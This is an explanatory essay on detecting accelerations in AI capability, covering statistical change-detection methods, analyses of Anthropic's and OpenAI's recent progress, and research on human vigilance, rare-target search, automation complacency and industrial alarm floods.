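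Noise lengthens the delay much more, because the formula squares δ, the size of the rise in standard deviations. If staff halve the scatter, δ doubles and the delay falls to about a quarter. Running each test four times and averaging the scores halves the scatter, provided the errors are independent. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all four runs share, such as one caused by a faulty grader.

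All of this assumes that staff know the normal level and that successive readings are independent, but neither assumption is reliable in AI research. A normal level estimated by averaging nine past models is typically off by a third of a standard deviation. If the estimate is too low by that much, the CUSUM chart with h = 5 gives a false alarm about every 85 readings instead of every 930. Checkpoints from one training run also share data and settings, so one lucky choice can raise several readings in a row, and CUSUM adds them up as if they were independent.

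### Two hundred charts at once

Most dashboards track many metrics, so false alarms add up. Suppose a laboratory reads 200 metrics every day, or 73,000 readings a year, and puts a one-sided limit of three standard deviations on each. If the noise is normally distributed, each reading has a 0.00135 chance of crossing the limit without any capability jump, which produces about 99 false alarms a year. If the readings are independent, these alarms fall on about 86 different days. If the metrics move together, the average number of false alarms is the same, but they come in clusters.

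To limit false alarms to one a year across the dashboard, the laboratory would have to raise each limit to 4.2 standard deviations. A step of three standard deviations would then take nearly nine readings to cross the limit, compared with two before. CUSUM charts can reach the same false-alarm rate with less delay. With h raised from 5 to about 9.3, they detect a step of three standard deviations in about four readings and a step of one in 19, up from 10.

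### When the trend itself steepens

A change of pace is harder to detect early, because at first it makes almost no difference. Suppose the slope of an index rises by b points a month. A model that arrives t months later then scores b × t points above the old trend on average, so later models carry much more evidence than early ones. The best estimate of b gives each model a weight in proportion to its t, and has a standard error of s / √(Σt²), where s is the scatter of the readings. If n models arrive each month, evenly spaced, Σt² after T months is about nT³/3. Dividing b by its standard error gives

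z = b × √(nT³/3) / s.

Suppose the slope rises by 1.5 points a month, the scatter is 2 points, and one new model arrives every two months (n = 0.5). Reaching z = 3 then requires T³ = 96, so T is about 4.6 months. By that time the newest models would be about 7 points above the old trend. Only two or three models arrive in that period, so the exact detection date depends on when they arrive. If they arrive in months 2 and 4, z reaches 3.4 in month 4. If they arrive in months 1, 3 and 5, z is only 2.4 in month 3 and passes 3 in month 5.

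These inputs are invented, and even with them 4.6 months is a lower bound, because it assumes that staff know both the old slope and the date of the break. If they search every possible date for a break, they are more likely to find one by chance and should require a higher z. At z = 4, T rises to 5.5 months. If they must also estimate the old trend from L months of earlier models, LT/(L + T) replaces T in the formula. With 19 months of history, the wait grows from 4.6 to 6.0 months for z = 3 and from 5.5 to 7.8 months for z = 4. The formula also describes an average case, so about half the time the evidence would still fall short of the required z after that wait.

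More frequent testing helps surprisingly little. Testing a new model every month instead of every two months shortens the 4.6 months only to 3.6, because the extra early readings lie so close to the old trend. Epoch AI avoids choosing a break date by fitting several kinds of curve to past data and comparing how well each predicts data left out of the fit. This guards well against mistaking noise for a bend, but it too needs enough later data to check the predictions against.

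### Anthropic's pace from October 2025 to November 2026

Anthropic's index began to rise faster in about October 2025. The company reported a bend six months later, when it announced Mythos Preview, and could hardly have reported it much sooner from the index alone. dprkay reads the current slope off METR's chart as 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the old slope, as METR later estimated, the slope increased by about 1.1 points a month. With the same illustrative scatter of 2 points and one model every two months, reaching z = 3 takes 5.5 months if the baseline is known and 7.7 months if it is estimated from 19 months of data. The earliest reasonable date for reporting the bend was therefore between about April and June 2026. The bend was visible at the early end of this range because Mythos Preview landed well above the trend line, which also made it unclear whether the faster pace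 would last.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which followed in August, lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company now considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. The private version was less clear-cut, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was a speedup just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

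The August report also covered unreleased models, one of which shows how hard it is to judge a single new reading. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that "Model 2" was 1.5 points ahead on the index, only about a month's progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 came out after Mythos Preview and scored 4.5 points lower, so differences of that size may be mostly noise. Model 2's 8-point lead over Mythos Preview is less than twice as large. Anthropic described Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but not a jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

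Published estimates then rose within weeks, from at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 system card in late September to about 1.7 in a Haiku model's card and 1.9 in METR's assessment (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The increase to 1.9 came from adding recent internal models. With public models alone, one could still argue for a single step at Mythos Preview and no lasting change.

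In early November, Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. METR published its assessment the same week. It found that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the period from March 2024, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

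The estimate also depends on which models are compared. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a ratio of 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR's two explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. A slow stretch before October 2025 would also exaggerate the later rise. Most of METR's team settled on "about twice as fast", partly because of evidence that Anthropic redacted, but a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

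A range this wide still supports the claim that the pace rose, since even the lowest estimate, 1.1, is slightly above one. It cannot show whether the pace has doubled, because two is well inside the range. More data would narrow the range only slowly, because the error of a slope shrinks with T to the power 1.5. Going from about 0.65 on either side to 0.1 would take roughly three and a half times as long, or about three and a half years at a constant pace. A threshold at exactly two is therefore a poor trigger for action if staff wait for proof from the index that they have crossed it.

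Thirteen months passed between the start of the change and METR's assessment. By the figures above, six to eight of those months were unavoidable because the change was gradual. The last 113 days, or nearly four months, ran from July 15, the last day the August report covers, to METR's finding that Anthropic's models may already have crossed the early warning threshold by that date. Of those days, 28 passed before METR's staff started work at the company, the investigation took 78, and publishing it took another week. The remaining one to three months could be due to either the gradual change or the assessment process, because an analyst who saw only the public models could still take Mythos Preview for a single step and had reason to wait.

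So gradual change accounts for about half the delay, and slow recognition and publication account for at least a quarter. These shares depend on the assumed scatter. People inside Anthropic also recognized the change before the public did. Low expectations may also have slowed recognition. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

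### Whether AI caused the acceleration

None of these charts can show why a pace changed, and Anthropic's threshold depends on the reason. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold's two conditions. Progress must be, or Anthropic must expect it to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating the research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but saw only the redacted assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already met both conditions.

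According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the faster pace by October 2026, while other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. The evidence for this estimate is much weaker than the evidence for the acceleration itself. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that might settle the question, but even the full record may not be enough, because METR found that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

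Cotra's arithmetic offers a rough check. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as on better methods, so for better methods alone to double the overall pace, they would have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the work has to speed up by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times, and somewhat more as the easy ideas run out. Cotra's final estimate is near tenfold. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times. The match is encouraging, but staff voted with emoji on an internal chat, and METR gave the result little weight.

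The blogger nostalgebraist proposed a different cause in a November 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Anthropic's progress on the public Epoch index roughly doubled in pace in late 2025, which may simply be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, arriving later than it did at OpenAI. OpenAI's pace on the index roughly doubled when it introduced reasoning models in 2024 and then stayed steady, while Anthropic's did not change at that time. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's doubling.

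A one-time gain from a new training method should make the line steeper but leave it straight, whereas AI that speeds up its own development should keep bending the line upward. Detecting a second bend would again take months, and METR's index analysis has so far established only one bend.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI helped but attributes less than half of the acceleration to it, and much of the rest to the computing power that researchers use for experiments. In his model, software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labor includes the work of AI. To double progress with labor alone, a company would need about 3.5 times as much labor. If it also doubles its computing power for experiments, it needs only twice as much labor. A company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas to test has a strong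 reason to buy that computing power.

How much credit AI deserves depends partly on how the contributions are counted. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made it more useful, neither the labor nor the purchase would have happened without AI. But estimating the effect of a limit on research compute still requires counting the two separately. Anthropic's pace very likely rose, and AI likely now contributes substantially, but the evidence does not support a figure as precise as 80%.

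### OpenAI's loss record

The second case uses a much less noisy measurement, pretraining loss. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 base models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki as saying that OpenAI gave competitors this information because the industry urgently needs shared safety measures.

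*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the loss record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out OpenAI's newest internal model, so the break does not depend on that one reading.

METR published its analysis within days of the data's release, but about nine months after the break in the trend. For people outside OpenAI, nearly all the delay came from waiting for the data to be released. OpenAI's staff could see each loss curve during training and could have compared it with the old trend much earlier. It is not publicly known whether they noticed a change of pace at the time.

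As with Anthropic, the chart leaves the cause open, and it may not even show a change of pace. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the commenter gw points to a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had also struggled to scale up pretraining in that period. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research and then quickly used computing power it already had. The result would be a large step followed by a few catch-up gains, which a two-line fit would show as a steeper slope. gw does not insist that this happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation. That seems right for a break of this size, especially when its date matches a known event. If the steep line continues well after the backlog has run out, gw's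 explanation will look much weaker.

The capability indices did not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation that METR published on December 5. Models may differ in how much they gain from producing more output tokens, such as a longer chain of reasoning. Two models with the same loss could then score differently, and a lower loss might raise the score less than expected. METR calls this a hypothesis and has reviewed it less thoroughly than its usual reports.

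Scores can also jump while the loss stays flat. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, a later reasoning model, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A CUSUM chart of the loss could not have detected that difference with any number of readings. To catch both kinds of change, a laboratory has to chart the loss and the scores separately and accept the extra false alarms.

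## How well people notice rare signals over long watches

Even when a capability jump shows clearly on a chart, no one can act on it until someone notices it. Psychologists began to study this kind of watching during the Second World War, when British aircrews searched for German submarines by radar. The crews were well trained and motivated, yet the longer they watched, the more often they missed the small blips that marked a submarine. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. According to Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, Mackworth wanted to find the best length for a radar operator's shift.

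### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth had each volunteer spend two hours watching a blank dial with a 6-inch pointer. The pointer moved one step every second and took 100 steps to go around. Twelve times in each half hour, or once in 150 movements, it jumped two steps at once, and the volunteer had to press a key. The gaps between jumps ranged from 45 seconds to 10 minutes.

| Half hour | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
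|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double jumps detected | 84% | 74% | 73% | 72% |

This fall is called the vigilance decrement. Most of it came early, as it did in later experiments. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on monitoring by tank crews, reports that the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. In very demanding tasks, it can begin within the first few minutes.

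Mackworth also found that a telephone call in the middle of the watch, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay special attention had no effect. The psychologists Raymond Klein and Brett Feltmate report these results in *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the research.

### Missing a signal or declining to report it

People may report fewer signals because they can no longer tell signals from background as well, or because they now want more evidence before they speak up. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that the evidence a watcher perceives varies from moment to moment, and that it is higher on average when a signal is present. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, describes how much evidence the person requires before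 reporting a signal. If H is the share of signals reported and F is the share of non-signals reported by mistake, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. A criterion of zero is neutral, and a higher one means more reluctance to report.

Suppose a watcher begins with 84% hits and 5% false alarms, and the hits later drop to 72%, as they did in Mackworth's experiment. The false alarms, which are invented here, show which of the two has changed:

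| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 84% | 5% | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| Later, if only the criterion changed | 72% | 2% | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Later, if only sensitivity changed | 72% | 11% | 1.8 | 0.3 |

A manager can lower a strict criterion by making doubtful readings easier to report, though this causes more false alarms. Restoring lost sensitivity requires a clearer signal or a fresh watcher.

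Early experiments gave conflicting results about whether sensitivity or the criterion changes during a watch. By 1977 the psychologist John Swets had concluded that the criterion almost always becomes stricter, and that this often explains the whole decline in detections. One reason may be that people start out expecting too many signals and gradually report fewer to match the true rate. Angus Craig found strong support for this in 30 published studies. Watchers who adjust this way are learning from experience, but they still miss more signals as a result.

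### When the decrement is largest

In 1995, Judi See and her colleagues reexamined whether people lose sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from non-signals, during a long watch. Their meta-analysis covered 42 studies with 138 experimental conditions. For each condition, they divided the fall in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the watch by a measure of the scatter in the data. The mean effect was 0.73 and the median 0.55, and sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions. They concluded that people often do lose sensitivity.

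The size of the effect depended on the type of task. In a successive task, people compare what they see with a standard they have to remember, such as the usual brightness of a light. In a simultaneous task, everything they need for the comparison is in view. For successive tasks with brightness or loudness, the predicted effect rose from near zero at slow rates of presentation to about 1.0 at the fastest. For simultaneous tasks with letters or digits, it rose to about 0.5. A faster rate slightly reduced the effect for simultaneous tasks with brightness or loudness and for successive tasks with letters or digits. A staff member who reads a score on its own and tries to remember last month's is doing a successive task, while one who sees the score plotted against its trend is doing a simultaneous one. Both, however, read far fewer values per minute than the volunteers in the fast conditions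 did.

The meta-analysis may overstate the loss of sensitivity. David Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that most modern vigilance tasks produce almost no false alarms. If a stricter criterion cuts the false-alarm rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, a session with a few hundred non-signals will probably show none in either case. Only the drop in hits is visible, so the formula gives a lower d′ even though sensitivity hasn't changed. To test this, they asked people to spot the names of four-legged animals and included a few other animals that were easy to mistake for targets. When they compared responses to only these animals with responses to the targets, they found a shift in criterion but no change in sensitivity.

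Critics replied that Thomson's team had ignored large parts of the literature, and Klein and Feltmate agree. Varying the strength of the signal and measuring how detection changes avoids the problem. Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani did this in 2021 and found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses, in which people failed to respond however strong the signal was. Another team applied the method to a larger data set and found evidence for lapses but not for lower sensitivity. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, also found a change of criterion in a continuous task. The stricter criterion is therefore the best-established part of the decrement. Sensitivity probably does fall too, mainly in fast tasks that rely on memory.

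### Rare targets that stay in view

Mackworth's double jump lasted only a moment, whereas a chart stays on the screen as long as anyone wants to look at it. A closer comparison is visual search, in which people examine a still image, such as an X-ray of a suitcase, and decide when to move on. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, a pattern called the low-prevalence effect.

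Experts also miss more signals when signals are rare. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, describes an experiment with breast X-rays from 50 women with cancer and 50 without. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* explains that the researchers slipped these cases into the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Radiologists there missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists read the same 100 cases in a session where half the patients had cancer, they missed 12%. The session differed from hospital work in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. But false alarms were somewhat less common in the hospital, as expected if radiologists there used a stricter criterion for flagging a case.

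People miss very rare targets even more often. Researchers have data from about 200 million searches in Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search luggage for forbidden items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those in fewer than 0.15%. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, the study itself, describes the relationship as logarithmic, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowers the detection rate by about the same amount.

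| Searchers | Misses when targets are more common | Misses when targets are rare |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers with simulated baggage | 7% (in half the images) | 30% (in 1%) |
| Radiologists with breast X-rays | 12% (in half the cases) | 30% (in under 1%) |
| Airport Scanner players | 8% (in over 1% of bags) | 73% (in under 0.15%) |

Some of these misses happen because people press the key too soon. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that after a long run of empty images, people get used to answering "nothing there" and may do so before they have finished looking. But eye-tracking studies show that searchers often never look directly at the rare target, and that when they do, they are more likely to dismiss it than they would a common one.

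The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven changes that Wolfe's group made to the task, including slowing responses and adding a second searcher. Detection improved only when the group added bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which is similar to planting test signals, but false alarms also increased.

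### Relying on a machine that usually works

In AI research, people often rely on a program for the first round of monitoring, such as the system that flags transcripts for Anthropic's reviewers. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment on this arrangement. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines for malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the system missed.

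The system's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the people with constant reliability had become much worse at catching the system's failures. They caught about a third of them, compared with about four fifths for the people whose system kept changing. But when monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied.

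People missed a steady system's failures when they also had other work to do and had come to assume they need not check it, so steadiness alone did not cause the misses. A researcher who has experiments to run and a dashboard open in another window is in much the same position. It is reasonable to spend less time checking a machine that rarely fails, as long as someone still checks often enough to notice if it begins to fail more often.

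*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found complacency in both experts and beginners, and simple practice did not eliminate it. The review also covers automation bias, in which people miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, or act on a wrong warning. Training and instructions did not prevent this bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. When an alert system stays silent, staff could therefore be more confident that nothing has changed than the system's record justifies.

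### Why attention fails

Researchers have proposed at least three explanations for these failures. One is that watching uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. People rate the mental workload of vigilance tasks as high, as Grier (2003) and her colleagues pointed out, although psychologists used to regard these tasks as boring but easy. The National Academies cite studies that found raised stress hormones, and one in which reported fatigue more than doubled during a 40-minute watch. Exhaustion also fits the larger decrement in fast, memory-heavy tasks. It fits less well with Mackworth's telephone call. It also fits less well with a 1958 experiment by Herbert Jenkins in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decrement, since exhausted resources would be unlikely to recover that quickly.

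Mind wandering may explain more of the misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, gave 60 people 1,420 searches each for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After one in four searches, the program asked whether the person had been thinking about the task or something else. People whose minds had wandered missed more Ts and more often reported a T that wasn't there. For displays that contained a T, a statistical model with mind wandering alone fit the accuracy data eight to ten times better than models that also included how rare the T was, and models without mind wandering fit far worse.

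The authors conclude that mind wandering accounts for much of the effect but not all of it, which is milder than their title. Even that goes a little further than the data, because they assigned people to rare or common targets but couldn't assign mind wandering. The group with rare targets reported clearly more wandering than the other group after displays that contained a T, but about the same amount after displays without one. Nobody could know beforehand which kind of display was coming, so some people may have missed the T, sensed that something was off and then decided that their minds must have been elsewhere. The authors also point out that the probes may have reduced wandering by pulling people's attention back to the task.

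The third explanation is opportunity cost. Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed in 2013 that the feeling of effort reflects the value of what else the mind could be doing. Each empty minute makes further watching seem less worthwhile, so people's attention shifts even though they are still able to watch. If so, the decrement should shrink when the stakes stay high until the end. Michael Esterman and colleagues tested this in *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* (2016). Participants started a ten-minute task with $18. When they lost a little with each error, their performance declined as usual. When a single mistake near the end could lose them the whole sum, it declined less, especially among people who already knew the task.

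Esterman's result supports opportunity cost over exhaustion alone, though ten minutes is a short watch and the decrement did not vanish. The explanations also overlap, since people who find a task worthless will probably let their minds wander. Klein and Feltmate expect no single cause to account for everything. A laboratory could address exhaustion with rest, but if people stop looking closely because it never brings a reward, even a rested researcher will skim the dashboard.

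### Whether the decrement appears in real work

Laboratory tasks differ from jobs in ways that could exaggerate the decrement. The volunteers are usually novices, nothing depends on their success, and they cannot look away and come back. Few studies have measured the decrement in actual work. In a very large one, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (2024), Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analyzed how 360 experts had read the mammograms of more than a million women. As the experts worked through a batch, they became faster and raised fewer false alarms, and their sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) did not change significantly, unlike the usual decrement.

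Some laboratory work also suggests that richer tasks hold attention better. In the 1960s, Jack Adams and his colleagues had people monitor displays with 6 to 36 places where a signal could appear. Performance declined little or not at all over several hours, according to the National Academies, although people missed many signals throughout. In another study, the decline disappeared after several hundred practice trials made detection automatic.

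Other evidence from trained people, including the wartime radar crews, is less encouraging. Soldiers on three hours of simulated sentry duty took longer and longer to spot pop-up targets, and the researchers recommended watches of an hour at most. The mammography experts may have done better because they chose their own pace and each image stayed in view until they had finished with it. Staff who read charts work in much the same way.

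The radiologists in Wolfe's account nevertheless missed 30% of the cancers. Performance can be poor throughout a shift without getting worse, and rarity makes targets easier to miss even in the first image of the day.

### What this means for a dashboard

The vigilance decrement itself should have little effect on someone who checks a dashboard for five minutes each morning, because the check ends before most of the decline sets in. It is a greater risk for an engineer who watches a live training run through the night, and sleep loss adds to that risk. In a simulated radar task, detection dropped from 100% to 70% as people went from 6 to 66 hours without sleep.

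A step in capability also stays on the chart, so a person who misses it at first can find it later. Donald Broadbent, one of the founders of the field, concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over a watch when signals persist. If each daily look misses the step with probability m, independently of earlier looks, a person needs 1/(1 − m) looks on average to find it. At the radiologists' miss rate of 30%, that is 1.4 looks, with a 0.2% chance of missing the step five days in a row. At the Airport Scanner players' rate of 73%, it is 3.7 looks, with a 21% chance of five misses in a row. With weekly looks and a 73% miss rate, detection would come an average of 19 days after the first look.

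The higher miss rate may be more realistic. If a jump happens once a year and staff check for it on 250 working days, only one check in 250 (0.4%) is the first that could reveal it, which is about the rate of cancer in breast screening. But each check covers many charts. On the 200-metric dashboard from the earlier example, a jump that first appears on a single chart is one reading among 73,000 a year, roughly a hundred times rarer than the rarest items in the game. A jump that moves 20 charts at once would be much easier to see.

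Repeated checks by the same person are also unlikely to be independent. Someone who decided on Monday that a high score was noise will probably think so again on Tuesday, and by the next month the score may look normal. A change in the pace of progress is even easier to get used to, because no single reading stands out.

The same noise that limits Shewhart's rule limits even a perfectly attentive reader. For a single reading, a step's d′ is its size in standard deviations. An attentive reader who accepts false alarms on 5% of ordinary readings would catch a step of three standard deviations 91% of the time but a step of one only 26% of the time, and inattention can only lower these rates.

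Expertise helps people judge what a reading means, but it can also narrow what they look for. In an experiment Wolfe describes, 24 radiologists searched chest scans for small white nodules, and only 4 reported a picture of a gorilla that the researchers had inserted into five slices of one scan. An engineer checking whether a run has crashed could similarly overlook an implausibly good score. People who find one abnormality also tend to miss a second, so a researcher who finds a grading error behind a surprising result might stop looking, even if the model has also improved.

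Nobody appears to have measured how often AI researchers overlook capability jumps on their own dashboards. The medical evidence is the best substitute, because it comes from experts who search for rare targets in images that stay in view, during their ordinary work. It suggests that one person looking once would miss a substantial share of visible jumps, perhaps 30%. The miss rate would be lower for a dramatic jump that everyone is talking about and higher for a modest one on a minor chart.

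### Adding a second watcher

The obvious remedy is to have two people watch. If each misses 30% of jumps and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of jumps, so the pair will catch 91%.

But some jumps are harder to see than others, and a jump that one person misses is more likely to be a hard one. Suppose two people each miss 10% of the easy jumps and 50% of the hard ones, and half of all jumps are hard. Each person misses 30% of jumps overall, and both miss ½ × (0.1² + 0.5²) = 13%. In general, the chance that both miss a jump is the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of that rate across jumps. If a saturated benchmark hides a jump completely, both people will miss it.

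Some experiments test whether people repeat their misses by showing them the same display twice. *Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi, 2025) reports that people looking for a T among Ls miss 5 to 10% of targets, largely at random, so missing one barely changes the chance of missing it again. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* included displays that could contain either of two kinds of target. People missed the same kind twice in 12.8% of these displays, compared with the 6.8% expected by chance. Capability jumps differ greatly in how visible they are, so monitors' misses are probably more like those in the second experiment than the first.

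Two people who share a display also read the same charts, expect the same trend and have heard the same explanation for last month's odd result. Each may relax because the other is watching. The National Academies found that some teams of monitors did better than a single person, others did no better, and one did worse. In one of these experiments, a companion improved a person's performance only if the companion could see how well that person was doing.

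Double reading can still be worthwhile, as in breast screening. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting extra cases for readers to find was no more effective than having two people screen each image. In the trial behind the Taylor-Phillips study, half of the second readers went through their batch in a different order from the first, so that the two would not tire on the same cases. This made no difference to the number of cancers found, which suggests that shared tiredness was not the main reason both readers missed a cancer. It is more likely that both found the same cases hard, and a second AI researcher who looks at the same dashboard as the first will have the same difficulty. A second researcher who reads the model's transcripts or tries it on unpublished problems could catch a jump that the charts don't show.

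## What happens when too many alarms arrive at once

Software can alert staff whenever a reading crosses a limit, so they do not have to watch charts all day. Refineries, chemical plants and power stations have relied on such alarms for decades. Unlike Mackworth's volunteers, who had too few signals to stay alert, plant operators often have too many, especially in an emergency. Engineers call it an alarm flood when alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. Two operators faced a severe alarm flood in 1994, just before an explosion at the Texaco refinery near Milford Haven in Wales.

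### The explosion at Milford Haven

A thunderstorm passed over the refinery on the morning of Sunday, July 24. Lightning cut the power for 0.4 seconds, and later power dips repeatedly stopped pumps and coolers. Lightning also set fire to vapor from the unit that distills crude oil. During the morning, staff shut down that unit and several others but kept running the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products, mainly for fuel.

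According to the accident database of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the cracker then lost its oil feed at 7:47 and regained it by 8:00, which made liquid levels in the unit swing. One of the unit's vessels, the debutanizer, separates butane and other light hydrocarbons from the product. Its outlet valve had stuck shut, but the control system showed it as open.

Liquid kept flowing into the debutanizer but could not leave by the normal route. When the vessel filled, the liquid escaped through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which carries waste gas to a stack for burning. The drum that catches stray liquid on that line overfilled, and liquid entered an outlet pipe designed for gas. The pipe, already weakened by corrosion, burst and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons. A heater about 110 meters away ignited the cloud 30 seconds later, at 13:23, more than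 five hours after the feed had returned.

The explosion injured 26 people, none of them seriously, partly because few staff were at work on a Sunday. The refinery was out of action for four and a half months, which cut Britain's refining capacity by about 10%. Damage and lost business came to about $148 million.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that the two operators had faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or 25 a minute. If they shared the alarms equally, each had on average 4.8 seconds to read an alarm, decide whether it mattered and act on it.

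The operators were focused on keeping the cracker running and did not realize that the valve was shut or that the debutanizer was filling with liquid that could not drain. They could have discovered the problem, despite the valve's false reading, by comparing the flow into the vessel with the flow out. But no screen gave an overview of the process, and their training had not prepared them for such a long upset. The Joint Research Centre lists training in simple balance checks like this one among the lessons of the accident.

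The regulator's summary, HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, attributes the accident to a combination of failures in management, equipment and control systems. Staff had maintained the instruments poorly and modified the plant without assessing the consequences. They should also have shut the cracker down. Excessive alarms made the operators' response less effective, but they were one cause among several. The operators had failed to find the closed valve for hours before the final 11 minutes, so fewer alarms at the end might not have prevented the explosion. But with an alarm every few seconds, they had very little chance of working out what they had missed.

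### Alarms that operators stop using

Fifteen years earlier, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania faced a similar flood of alarms. A relief valve failed to close, and the reactor lost coolant. The President's Commission on the accident found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and that operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. IOGP's *Lessons in alarm management for well operations* (2024), a report by an oil and gas industry association, adds that the operators believed for several hours that the cooling system was working. By the time they understood the problem, a significant part of the fuel had melted.

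According to the President's Commission, the company that designed the control room had recognized the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it. The Commission also records a shift supervisor's testimony that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit, even during normal operation. Operators who see that many every day learn to work around them and could easily overlook a new one.

People may also stop using alarms altogether. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing from a human performance group in the oil and gas industry, describes an Australian gas plant that exploded in 1998. Its operators routinely ignored alarms because they received 300 to 400 a day, and 8,500 during one incident. ISA's *From alarm floods to highly protected status* describes another plant, where staff left the alarm horn disabled because so many alarms were a nuisance. Important equipment then sometimes shut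 down without anyone noticing, which interrupted production.

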